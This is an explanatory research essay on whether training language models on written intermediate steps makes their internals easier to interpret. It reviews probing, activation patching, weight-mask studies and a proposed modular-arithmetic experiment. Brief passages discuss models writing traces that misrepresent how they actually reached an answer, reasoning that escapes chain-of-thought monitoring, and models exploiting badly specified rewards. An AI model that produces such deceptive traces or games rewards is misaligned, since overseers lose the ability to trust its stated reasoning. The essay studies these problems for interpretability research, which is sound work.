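# Does training on human task decompositions make a model's internal computation easier to understand?

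## What decomposition training is and why it might make models easier to understand

Decomposition training trains a machine-learning model on the intermediate steps or subquestions of a problem as well as its final answer. Answer-only training uses the same questions and final answers but leaves out the steps. For example, an answer-only training example pairs the question "(2 + 3) × 4" with "20". A decomposition example pairs the same question with "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20", and the model learns to write both the steps and the answer.

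Both models may give the right answer, but it is harder to establish how each one reached it. A language model turns text into text using billions of learned numbers, called weights, which have no labels, whereas people who break a problem into steps label each step. If a model trained on those steps developed one internal part for the addition and another for the multiplication, a researcher would know in advance what to look for and could check or repair each part separately. If the model only learned to write the steps and arrived at 20 some other way, the written solution would misrepresent how the model computed the answer.

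In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) ran an early comparison of language models trained with and without intermediate steps. They taught models to add numbers of up to eight digits using a "scratchpad", where the model writes out each digit and carry before giving the sum. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved these problems, while answer-only models failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested. On longer sums of nine and ten digits, answer-only models failed completely, while scratchpad models improved steadily with size. When the task was to evaluate polynomials, accuracy after training was 50.7% with steps and 31.8% without. But when models had only 374 Python programming tasks to learn from, one that predicted a program's output directly got 10% right, and one that first wrote out the execution line by line got 5%. These results measure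 only the accuracy of the answers, not how training changed the network.

Imitating written steps is the simplest form of decomposition training. Developers can also reward steps through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions and training adjusts its weights to favor those that score higher. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard scores. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward is a sum over steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t rates step t given the question and the steps so far. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when answers are easy to check, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards are harder to collect, and models can exploit a badly specified one. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses outcome rewards alone, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).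 This produces an in-between case, in which models write out steps that nobody scored.

### From question to answer inside the network

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short numbers. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers that a stack of layers revises in turn. These numbers are the model's internal activity, or activations. Each layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads bring in information only from the current and earlier tokens. MLPs work on the current token alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the arrangement to an addressable memory that attention heads read from and write to. After the last layer, the network converts the activations into a probability for every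 token in its vocabulary.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. To get the next token, the software appends the first to the text and runs the network again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each run has only the learned weights and the text so far to work from. To answer (2 + 3) × 4 in one go, the model must therefore do both the addition and the multiplication within the fixed number of layers in the pass that produces "20". With steps, an earlier pass produces "5", which is added to the text. The pass that produces "20" can then use attention to look up the 5 and only has to multiply it by 4.

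Nye and colleagues counted this among the main advantages of the scratchpad. A model can spend more passes on a harder problem, and it can keep intermediate results in the text instead of in its internal activity. But it doesn't have to use those results, because the question is still in the text too. The pass that writes "20" could use the 5 or recompute the answer from "(2 + 3) × 4", and the finished text would be the same.

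### Correct steps, faithful steps and legible internals

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. A trace is valid if it is a correct derivation for the problem, and a right answer does not guarantee a valid trace. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One was trained to imitate human-written solutions, and the other was rewarded only for correct final answers, though it also wrote out steps. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 22.3% and 23.5%. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a mistaken step in 11.4% from the imitating model and 19.8% from the outcome-trained model, though both figures have wide uncertainty ranges because the raters disagreed.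 One trace included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct number of face masks.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. A valid trace can be unfaithful. For example, "2 + 3 = 5, 5 × 4 = 20" is correct arithmetic even if the model didn't use the 5 to get 20. Uesato and colleagues warned that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

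The terms legible, modular and circuit are useful for describing the network itself. Internals are legible if a person can say what each part computes and predict the effect of changing it. Researchers who work on monitoring AI systems also apply "legible" to a model's written reasoning, or trace, which could be easy to read even if the internals were not. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure of how legible a trace is, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates traces that are hard to follow from traces that leave out information the reader needs.

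A network is modular if it has parts that each perform one subtask, and a researcher can remove one without harming the others. A circuit is the small set of components and connections that produces a given behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Finding circuits does not establish that a network is modular, because the circuits for addition and multiplication might use the same attention heads. A researcher could still describe both circuits exactly, but removing those heads would break both operations.

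### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the sum a + b, from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activity contains information about the sum. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this success shows only a correlation, and that the model may never use the information the probe finds.

The logit lens applies a network's final conversion step to the activity at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, to see which tokens rank highest. nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, with the caveat that it shows only some of what is going on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to give plausible readings for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly available language models.

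Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal activity with activity from another run to see how the output changes. A researcher might run the model on (2 + 6) × 4, save the activity at one layer and one token, and then run the model on (2 + 3) × 4 with the saved activity in place of the original. If the answer moves from 20 toward 32, the saved activity carried information that distinguishes the two problems, which could be the sum 8 or just the digit 6.

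Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also called causal tracing and that the direction of the patch matters. Copying activity from a successful run into a failing one shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction shows what is necessary for it. The two tests can pick out different components, for instance when a backup component takes over from a damaged one.

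Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens and probes to problems of this kind in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operations, and looked at the answer it gave immediately. It got 4,401 right. In 63.6% of those, the logit lens showed the intermediate result (the 5 in the running example) as the top-ranked token somewhere between layers 16 and 27. In the rest, the result may have been missing, or present in a form that the lens does not show. A linear probe could recover the intermediate result from just after the first layer. For sums, this is weaker evidence that the model had computed the result, because a linear probe with access to a 2 and a 3 can add them itself.

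So a model that can't write out steps often computes the intermediate result anyway. Llama's training text almost certainly included worked arithmetic, so it is not a pure answer-only model. Even so, finding a 5 inside a network is poor evidence that decomposition training caused it. A difference between models with and without that training would be better evidence, but the difference would have to involve separate parts as well as intermediate values.

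### Where the hope came from

Much of the hope that decomposition could make AI systems understandable goes back to Ought, a non-profit research organisation that presented its work on "factored cognition" in 2018. Factored cognition means breaking sophisticated thinking down into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question, but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 copies of its own. Ought wanted to record people doing such tasks and train models to imitate them.

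Whether a system is aligned, meaning that all its work goes toward the task people want help with, depends on how it makes decisions. Ought's researchers pointed out in 2018 that ordinary training on behaviour leaves this process unobserved and controls it only implicitly. To address this, they proposed internal supervision, in which people would supervise the cognitive process as well as the inputs and outputs.

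In Ought's scheme, each worker did one small task in a separate workspace, with a short time limit and no hidden memory of the other tasks, so that a person could inspect everything that passed between workers. The long-term plan also included distillation, in which one fast network learns to imitate a whole tree of these workers. Ought acknowledged that this network would reproduce the tree's answers but not its individual reasoning steps, and that people might need interpretability tools to check it. So the ability to inspect the tree would not necessarily carry over to the network's internal computation.

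By 2022 Ought was describing the choice as one between process-based and outcome-based systems. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes process-based systems as built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, and outcome-based systems as built on end-to-end optimisation, with supervision of final results. Most real systems fall between the two. According to Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), less black-box computation and less uninterpretable intermediate state would make it easier for people to know what each component does.

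Ought also conceded in that essay that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training selects whatever weights make the whole network work well. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero has one network that represents the position, a second that predicts how the position will change after a move, and a third that evaluates positions and proposes moves. All three are trained together to maximise reward, so the second network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game.

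### Why steps might shape the network, and why they might not

Training on steps might make a model easier to understand because it ties errors to particular steps. In answer-only training, a wrong final answer doesn't show where the mistake occurred. With steps, a wrong "5" produces its own error before the multiplication, so the correction should fall mainly on whatever does the addition. Addition also appears in many other problems. Rewarding a network for each correct sum, wherever it occurs, could encourage it to represent sums explicitly, and a single reusable adder would be an efficient way to do that. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* presents a version of this view, that feedback at each stage encourages explicit incremental computation and more faithful stepwise reasoning.

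Sceptics can point to the same training signal. It scores the token "5", and every internal route to that token scores equally well. Within a single forward pass, training therefore favours no particular computation behind "5", just as it favoured none behind "20". Every pass uses the same weights, so nothing reserves some of them for addition. Once the 5 is in the text, the network also has less need to store it internally. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scratchpads as a way to offload multi-step computation into observable tokens. This could make each pass simpler without making it more modular.

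A model may also not need supervised steps to represent steps. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models, which read a written solution and score it, to predict only whether the final answer would be right. The predictions agreed with labels for the correctness of each step 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used in training only 77% of the time. They cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. If the correctness of the steps almost determines the correctness of the answer, a model that judges answers well must carry information about the steps. If this also holds for models that solve problems, training on answers alone could produce some of the same internal structure as decomposition training, whose advantage would then be smaller.

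Whether a model needs written steps depends largely on how hard the problem is for one forward pass. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes, drawing on earlier work, that the steps become a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks they are optional, and models can do more and more without them, which *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats as a threat to monitoring models by reading their steps. Extra tokens can help even when they state no steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when meaningless filler, such as counting, came before the answer. So when a model answers better after writing more, the network may have taken on the structure of the steps, that structure may have moved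 out of the network into the text, or the steps may only mask some other computation.

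## Setting up a fair comparison between training on steps and training on answers

Experiments can test each of these three hypotheses. The carry-over hypothesis is that decomposition training gives the network internal parts that match the steps. The offloading hypothesis is that it moves structure into the written text, so each forward pass does less but does not necessarily become more modular. The cover hypothesis is that the model writes the steps but computes the answer in a different way that isn't divided into steps.

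### What each hypothesis predicts

A researcher can probe the network for an intermediate value, disable part of the network, or edit a written step and see whether the answer changes. The table gives the predictions for (2 + 3) × 4, where "other models" means models that never trained on valid steps.

| Hypothesis | Probing for the 5 | Disabling the part that seems to add | Changing the written 5 to 6 |
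|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | The 5 is clearer than in other models, even when the model answers directly | Sums fail and products survive | The answer becomes 24 |
| Offloading | The 5 appears as the model writes it, but is no clearer than in other models when the model answers directly | Sums and products suffer together, as in other models | The answer becomes 24 |
| Cover | The 20, or partial results from another route, may appear before the model writes any steps | The written sum goes wrong but the answer can stay right | The answer stays 20 |

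No single column is enough to distinguish the hypotheses. Editing the trace can provide evidence against the cover hypothesis, but it can't distinguish carry-over from offloading, because a network with its own multiplier could also read the 5 from the text. A researcher has to disable parts of the network to distinguish those two.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, turn the editing test into a score, the intervention faithfulness rate. For each problem j, the researcher makes a set Iⱼ of edits that ought to change the answer. Each edit i scores fⱼᵢ = 1 if the answer changes as expected and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the average over edits and then over the N problems:

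IFR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σᵢ fⱼᵢ

Probing for intermediate values is more informative when a model answers directly than when it writes out its steps. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3, a large open model, as it solved small systems of equations. When the model answered at once, the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers of the pass that produced the answer. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, so finding a 5 at that point shows little more than that the model is about to write "5".

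### Where the steps come from

The result may also depend on who or what decomposed the tasks. People can write the steps, as they did for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues used. This is expensive because a written solution provides hundreds of tokens of supervision per question, compared with one to four for a final answer.

People can instead grade steps that a model has written. The decomposition is then the model's own, and people only filter it. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first major mistake in each solution. They dropped about 20% of the data because some raters agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 graded solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels for competition mathematics and let raters choose "neutral" when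 a step was ambiguous.

An algorithm can generate steps without this disagreement. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The solution always reduces the leftmost part it can, so each problem has only one possible chain. The experiment trains a small three-layer network with only the first L steps of each chain shown. Raising L from zero to the full length gradually changes answer-only training into full decomposition training.

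A fourth option is to answer each subquestion in a separate run, as in Ought's scheme. A run given only "5 × 4" has to use the 5, because its input doesn't include 2 + 3. Uesato and colleagues exempt such strictly modular systems from their warning that written steps may not represent a model's reasoning. But if one network answers every subquestion, its internal parts can be as entangled as before, because only the runs are separate.

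Most experiments on models' internal computation use algorithmic steps, so researchers know the correct intermediate value for every problem and can label the data for a probe automatically. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), for example, probes on a model trained with synthetic word problems predicted with at least 97.9% accuracy whether one quantity depended on another. People skip steps, merge them and vary their order when they write solutions, so applying such results to human decompositions is an extrapolation.

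*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gives a reason to take that gap seriously. The task, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero modulo 10. The paper compares two sets of valid, algorithm-generated traces. One set listed the sums of all pairs in a fixed order. The other used earlier results to decide what to check next, which is closer to how people work. Models trained on a mix of fixed-order traces and rows of dots learned to solve the problem with only dots in place of the steps. With the adaptive traces, eight of nine training runs failed to produce this ability.

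### Earlier comparisons of steps and outcomes

The best-known comparisons measured the quality of answers and traces, not internals. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared a model that imitated human steps with one rewarded for outcomes. With answers chosen by majority vote over 96 attempts at each problem, the two models had similar final-answer error, 22.3% for the imitating model and 23.5% for the outcome-rewarded one, but the rate of wrong steps behind right answers was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. When a reward model chose among the attempts instead, final-answer error fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. The rate of wrong steps behind right answers also fell, to 4.4% and 12.4%, but the gap between the models remained.

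The outcome-rewarded model in this experiment also wrote steps, and it started from a prompt containing five worked examples, so this was not a comparison with answer-only training as defined here. The experiment shows that supervising steps can improve traces without changing the answers much, but not whether the networks' internal computation differed.

Lightman and colleagues compared step-trained and outcome-trained reward models on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their best step-trained model, choosing among many attempts by a fixed solver, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. But its training data differed in size and selection from the outcome-trained model's data. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, with three training runs for each kind of label. Step labels still gave better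 results. This experiment is a good template for a fair test, although it trained models to evaluate solutions, not to produce them.

Theory gives less reason to expect a large advantage from grading steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total rewards needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from a reward for each step. The proof requires training data that cover the situations the final model will meet. It also assumes that the learner sees every step but not its grade, so it doesn't apply to models that see no steps.

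In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* went further and argued that outcome rewards can themselves teach a model about steps. Its judge model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, and then marks each step and the whole solution as right or wrong. Training rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model's score for locating the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

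The theoretical argument is a lower bound on information:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Here R is the network's internal representation before it writes anything, Z is the written thoughts, Y is the correctness of each step, and D is the correctness of the whole solution. The left side measures how much the thoughts reveal about the correctness of the steps beyond what R contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D before the model starts writing. The bound subtracts H_b(Pₑ), the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate Pₑ, and H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about D that would remain if the correctness of every step were known. Suppose the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong given R (1 bit), the judge errs 11% of the time (0.5 bits), and knowing the correctness of every step would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The thoughts must then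 carry at least 0.4 bits about the correctness of the steps beyond what R contains.

The bound becomes weak if the model can guess the verdict without writing, if training fails to reduce its errors, or if the steps don't settle the outcome. The steps often don't settle the outcome for AI agents that use tools, and there the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The model must also be able to express its checking in words. One weaker model kept improving its verdicts while its judgments of individual steps got worse. When the judge had to give its labels without writing any thoughts, the gain on steps was 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could write them.

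A model that writes steps and is trained on outcomes is therefore a poor control, because it may learn about the steps anyway. Still, the result does not support carry-over, because the bound concerns information that the text adds to the network's initial representation, which is closer to offloading. The effect also did not extend to the same kind of model trained to solve problems with final-answer rewards, whose score for finding wrong steps fell from 63.8 to 62.8.

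### The models a fair test needs

In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) point out that the contribution of steps is hard to isolate in large language models because training data and model size also affect performance. With small networks, a researcher can train every version from scratch and change one thing at a time.

The basic comparison is between a model trained only on answers and a model trained on valid steps. Besides seeing the content of the steps, the second model has more tokens over which to compute, receives more training signal, and usually ends up more accurate. Any of these differences could change the network's internals.

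**Filler tokens** help to control for extra computation. The model gets a row of dots as long as the steps would have been, followed by the answer. If dots raise accuracy as steps do, the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the steps' content. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) applied this reasoning to a trained model. Pfau and colleagues showed that the benefit from dots can be large. On 3SUM problems with 12 items, models reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without.

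However, filler is an imperfect control. The successful models had also trained on valid steps. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on slightly longer problems in all three runs, so a filler model may fail because it never learned to use the dots. Written steps can also support both parallel calculations and long chains in which each result depends on the one before, while dots support only parallel calculations.

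Training on **meaningless steps** of equal length controls for the extra training signal that steps provide. Answer-only training corrects the network on one token per problem, while training on steps corrects it on every token in the trace. *CoT Information* (2025) expresses the value of this extra signal as a ratio that is always at least 1. A ratio of 10 would mean that the network learns about as much from one example with steps as from ten without. Swapping in the steps of a different problem keeps the number and format of the scored tokens the same, but the steps no longer help with the answer.

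Random steps are also impossible to predict, so the model can learn little from them except their format. A stricter version would use steps that the model can learn but that don't help, such as a fixed arbitrary number for each pair of inputs.

### Equal accuracy, repeated runs and unfamiliar problems

Higher accuracy is a confound because a network that mostly guesses may not have learned addition. If a researcher compares it with a network that solves the problem, their internals might differ only because one of them learned to add. The simplest remedy is to use a problem that every version can learn.

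Such a problem is not always available. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), four-layer networks had to track the state of a simple machine through 15, 20 or 25 updates. They learned this easily when trained on steps, but not at all when trained only on final answers. Pfau and colleagues gave their answer-only models 25 passes through the data, against five for the others, and these models still did worse on longer problems. In these cases a researcher can compare the networks at moments in training when their accuracy is equal, but this means studying the better model before it has finished training. The researcher can also look only at problems that all the networks solve, though these may be the easiest ones.

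Each version also needs several training runs from different random starting weights (seeds). *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier work in which networks all scored above 99% on familiar test problems, but their accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from almost zero to over 90%. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that language models from different seeds mostly agree on familiar data and differ much more on new kinds of data. With only one run per version, a researcher could mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of decomposition training.

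Testing a network on problems unlike its training data can reveal which procedure it learned. Takanami and Pehlevan trained a simplified model on a few steps of gradient descent, a method that fits an equation to data through repeated small corrections, then ran it for more steps. Depending on the training data, the model reproduced the method exactly, settled at a limited error, or moved steadily further from the answer. When each problem had few data points, adding more step data at first made the long runs worse. A model that performs well over the trained number of steps may therefore not have learned a reusable step.

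### A worked design: (a + b) × c modulo 23

For example, a small network could learn to compute (a + b) × c modulo 23. Modulo 23, every number is between 0 and 22, so each can be a single token. For (9 + 17) × 6, the sum is 26, which is 3 modulo 23, and the answer is 3 × 6 = 18. If we leave out c = 0, there are 23 × 23 × 22 = 11,638 problems, few enough to run all of them through every model.

Because 23 is prime, different sums always give different answers for the same c, so changing the written 3 to 5 should change the answer from 18 to 7 if the model uses the written sum. A linear probe given only 9 and 17 can add them, but it can't also take the remainder correctly for every pair, so a successful probe is better evidence here than in ordinary arithmetic. The model could also multiply first: 9 × 6 leaves 8, 17 × 6 leaves 10, and 8 + 10 = 18. It would then not need the 3, so the researcher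 should probe for the 8 and the 10 as well.

In all four versions, half of the training examples go straight from question to answer. The other half differ:

- The answer-only model gets more direct examples.
- The valid-steps model gets "9 + 17 = 3" before the answer 18.
- The meaningless-steps model gets a line from another problem, such as "4 + 11 = 15", before the answer 18.
- The filler model gets five dots before the answer 18.

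The direct half lets the researcher compare all four networks on the same task, answering a question in a single pass. Training on steps can make these direct answers better or worse. Pfau and colleagues found that mixing worked solutions into the training data improved direct answers on some 3SUM problems and worsened them on a related task.

To disable addition, the researcher needs problems that isolate it. Setting c = 1 leaves a pure sum, and setting b = 0 leaves a pure product, without changing the format. The researcher uses one set of problems to find the components that matter most for pure sums, disables them, and tests the model on both operations with another set.

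For the out-of-distribution test, the researcher can leave 50 combinations of sum and multiplier out of training. One combination might be every problem where the sum in brackets is 3 and c is 6, regardless of which numbers give the 3. Each combination covers 23 problems, so this removes 1,150. A random tenth of the remaining problems serves as the in-distribution test. Training each of the four versions with five seeds gives 20 networks.

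Suppose all 20 reach 99% on familiar direct questions. The invented numbers below show how the outcomes would differ. The last three rows are alternative results for the valid-steps model.

| Invented result | Probe finds the sum on direct questions | Pure sums still correct after disabling | Pure products still correct after disabling | Answers that follow an edited sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three control models | 70% | 35% | 40% | not applicable |
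| Valid steps, favouring carry-over | 97% | 6% | 96% | 95% |
| Valid steps, favouring offloading | 71% | 36% | 41% | 95% |
| Valid steps, favouring cover | 70% | 34% | 42% | 3% |

The carry-over row counts as evidence only because the controls gave different results. If the filler model had also kept 96% of its products and lost nearly all its sums, extra computation would be enough to explain the separation. If the meaningless-steps model had shown this pattern, the extra training signal would be a more likely cause than the content of the steps. If the answer-only model had shown it too, the task itself would tend to produce separate parts, however the model was trained.

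If the separation appeared in only two of five valid-steps runs, decomposition training would at most make it more likely. What looked like a multiplier might be a set of memorised cases if the separation disappeared on the 50 new combinations.

The results could also combine predictions from different rows. A network might stop adding correctly but still multiply correctly, as carry-over predicts, while its answers ignore the edited sum. It would then have separate parts for addition and multiplication, but it would recompute the 3 from the question instead of using the sum in its trace. Its internals could therefore be legible even though its trace is unfaithful.

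## Testing whether each subtask has its own part of the network

If carry-over holds, a model trained on steps should have one part that adds and another that multiplies. To test this, a researcher must find the weights that would make up each part. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used weight masks to do this. A weight mask is a list with a one for each weight to keep and a zero for each weight to remove. The researcher searches for a small set of weights that can still do one subtask, then deletes that set and sees what else stops working.

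### How a weight mask works

The researcher first trains the model on the whole task and freezes it, so that its weights can't change any more. The next step is to choose problems that isolate one subtask, such as pure sums. If θ stands for the frozen weights, m for the mask and M for the model, the kept part and the model without that part are:

kept part: M(x; θ ⊙ m)

model with the part removed: M(x; θ ⊙ (1 − m))

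The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so a weight with a 1 in the mask stays as it was and a weight with a 0 becomes zero. The search then looks for the mask that minimises

L(M(·; θ ⊙ m)) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

where L is the error on the chosen subtask and λ is a price for each weight kept. Without this price, the search could simply keep the whole model.

Gradient descent works by small changes, so it can't directly train a mask that either keeps or removes each weight. Csordás and colleagues gave each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9, and trained the probabilities. At each training step, they used these probabilities to draw a random mask of ones and zeros. The final mask kept every weight whose probability was above one half. Masks with fractional values would have been easier to train, but they could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

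The penalty for keeping weights, λ, has to be set carefully. If it is too low, the mask includes weights that the subtask doesn't need, and two subtasks seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask leaves out weights that matter. Csordás and colleagues set λ by training a mask on the whole task, raising λ until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) summarises the tests with two difference scores. The kept score is the kept part's accuracy on the chosen subtask minus its accuracy on the other subtask. The removal score is the same difference for the model with that part removed. In a modular network the kept score is positive and the removal score is negative, while both are close to zero in an entangled network.

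The table gives invented results for a mask trained on pure sums in a network that computes (a + b) × c modulo 23. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Invented case | Kept part: sums, products | Kept score | After removal: sums, products | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adder | 97%, 5% | +92 | 8%, 94% | −86 |
| Entangled operations | 96%, 91% | +5 | 6%, 7% | −1 |
| Adder built partly from shared weights | 97%, 5% | +92 | 6%, 9% | −3 |
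| Adder the model can do without | 97%, 5% | +92 | 95%, 96% | −1 |

The kept score is the same in three of the four cases, although only one of those networks has a separate adder that it relies on. The removal score identifies that network but can't distinguish the other cases from one another. A score near zero can mean both operations failed or both survived, so the researcher also has to look at the accuracies.

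### Separate parts for different operations, and for the same one

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights whenever the same function comes up (reuse). A network could have either property without the other. They didn't train any of their networks on written steps, so the results show how much modularity answer-only training produces.

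To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to select the operation. They used a feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several time steps. In both networks, the part found for addition got 100% of sums right and at most 3% of products. The part found for multiplication was just as selective.

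Removal gave a less clear result. With its addition part deleted, the feedforward network got 13% of sums and 69% of products right, a removal score of −56. With its multiplication part deleted, it got 17% of products and 20% of sums right, a score of −3. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so deleting it removed much more of the network. In the LSTM, deleting either part left accuracy on both operations at 6% or below. Only the feedforward network's addition part came close to being removable, and without it the network still got almost a third of products wrong.

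To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned a separate adder for each pair, although one could have served both. Deleting the weights for the first pair left the feedforward network with 20% accuracy on that pair and 94% on the second, and the LSTM with 2% and 100%. The masks can detect sharing when it exists. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that both pairs used the same hidden layers, the masks showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

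Whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they were the same operation. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary networks are bad at routing data. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different numbers to it in the same form, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

They doubted that attention would solve this. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, one layer can do both multiplications in a × b + c × d. But in a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has different weights. They thought attention might still help if all functions had the same inputs and outputs and each processing step carried out just one function.

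Training on written steps comes fairly close to that arrangement, because a model can use the same layers for each step. This gives some reason to expect reuse, but less reason to expect separation, because addition and multiplication would also have the same inputs and outputs. When they did in the first experiment, they shared much of the network.

### Different weights for new combinations

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether networks use the same weights for new combinations of familiar operations. They used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network translates into actions. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind. Then they trained masks on a restricted set, for example one where "jump" appeared only by itself. The restricted set still contained enough information to work out all the rules.

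Accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply when the networks used only the weights kept for the restricted set. If the networks had learned general rules, those weights should have handled the missing combinations too. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the "jump" action. Similarly, in a transformer trained on school mathematics, masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones that follow the same rules. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations, and that the parts they found do not tend to support compositional solutions, in which general-purpose parts combine to solve new problems.

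Lepori and colleagues object that these masks isolated sets of problems rather than operations. For example, nobody searched the SCAN networks for a part that performs "repeat". A network might have such a part and also some weights that it uses only for certain combinations.

### Networks that combine two rules

Lepori and colleagues searched directly inside networks for the parts of a combined rule. Each network had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three of the images each showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or learn a single template for images with both.

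In one set of test problems, the odd image broke only the "inside" rule, and in the other it broke only the "touching" rule. A part that detects only "inside" should solve the first set and score at chance (25%) on the second. Two further tasks combined these rules with the number of shapes in the image.

The language tasks used sentences in the same way. In a sentence such as "the pilot near the trees sleeps", the subject and verb are both singular, and in the odd sentence one of them was plural. Another pair of tasks used pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves", and the nouns they refer to.

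The vision models were ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, two standard image-recognition networks, and the language model was BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers. A vision transformer never learned the image tasks well enough to test. Nearly all the other networks solved over 99% of the combined problems. For each task, Lepori and colleagues trained three networks from different random starting weights, and trained three masks per subtask in each network.

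Kept scores were generally positive and removal scores generally negative, as expected if the networks were modular. In one ResNet50, masks for the same rule overlapped far more than masks for different rules. But the separation was often partial. When ResNet50 had to combine "touching" with the number of shapes, removing the part for "touching" left counting mostly intact, but removing the part for counting showed little separation between the two. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network used a small part to detect touching and spread counting more widely. This is doubtful because, in their own figures, the part for "touching" contained many more weights than the part for counting in two of the three networks.

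These networks were also trained only on answers, with no labels for "inside" or "number", but they still learned partly separate detectors for the two. Separate parts alone are therefore not evidence that a decomposition used in training has carried over into the network.

BERT-Small's removal scores showed separate parts more reliably when the model had been pretrained on ordinary text (given general training before the task itself) than when it started from random weights. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images from the three tasks made no clear difference. The BERT-Small result suggests that if a researcher compared a pretrained model trained on steps with an answer-only model trained from scratch, pretraining could explain a difference between them.

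Comparing networks with unequal accuracy can also mislead. Csordás and colleagues found that networks that had not learned their task well tended to share more weights between subtasks.

More recent work has also given mixed results. According to *Specialist Mediators* (2026), evidence from masks shows that standard networks often fail to develop clean modules for each task.

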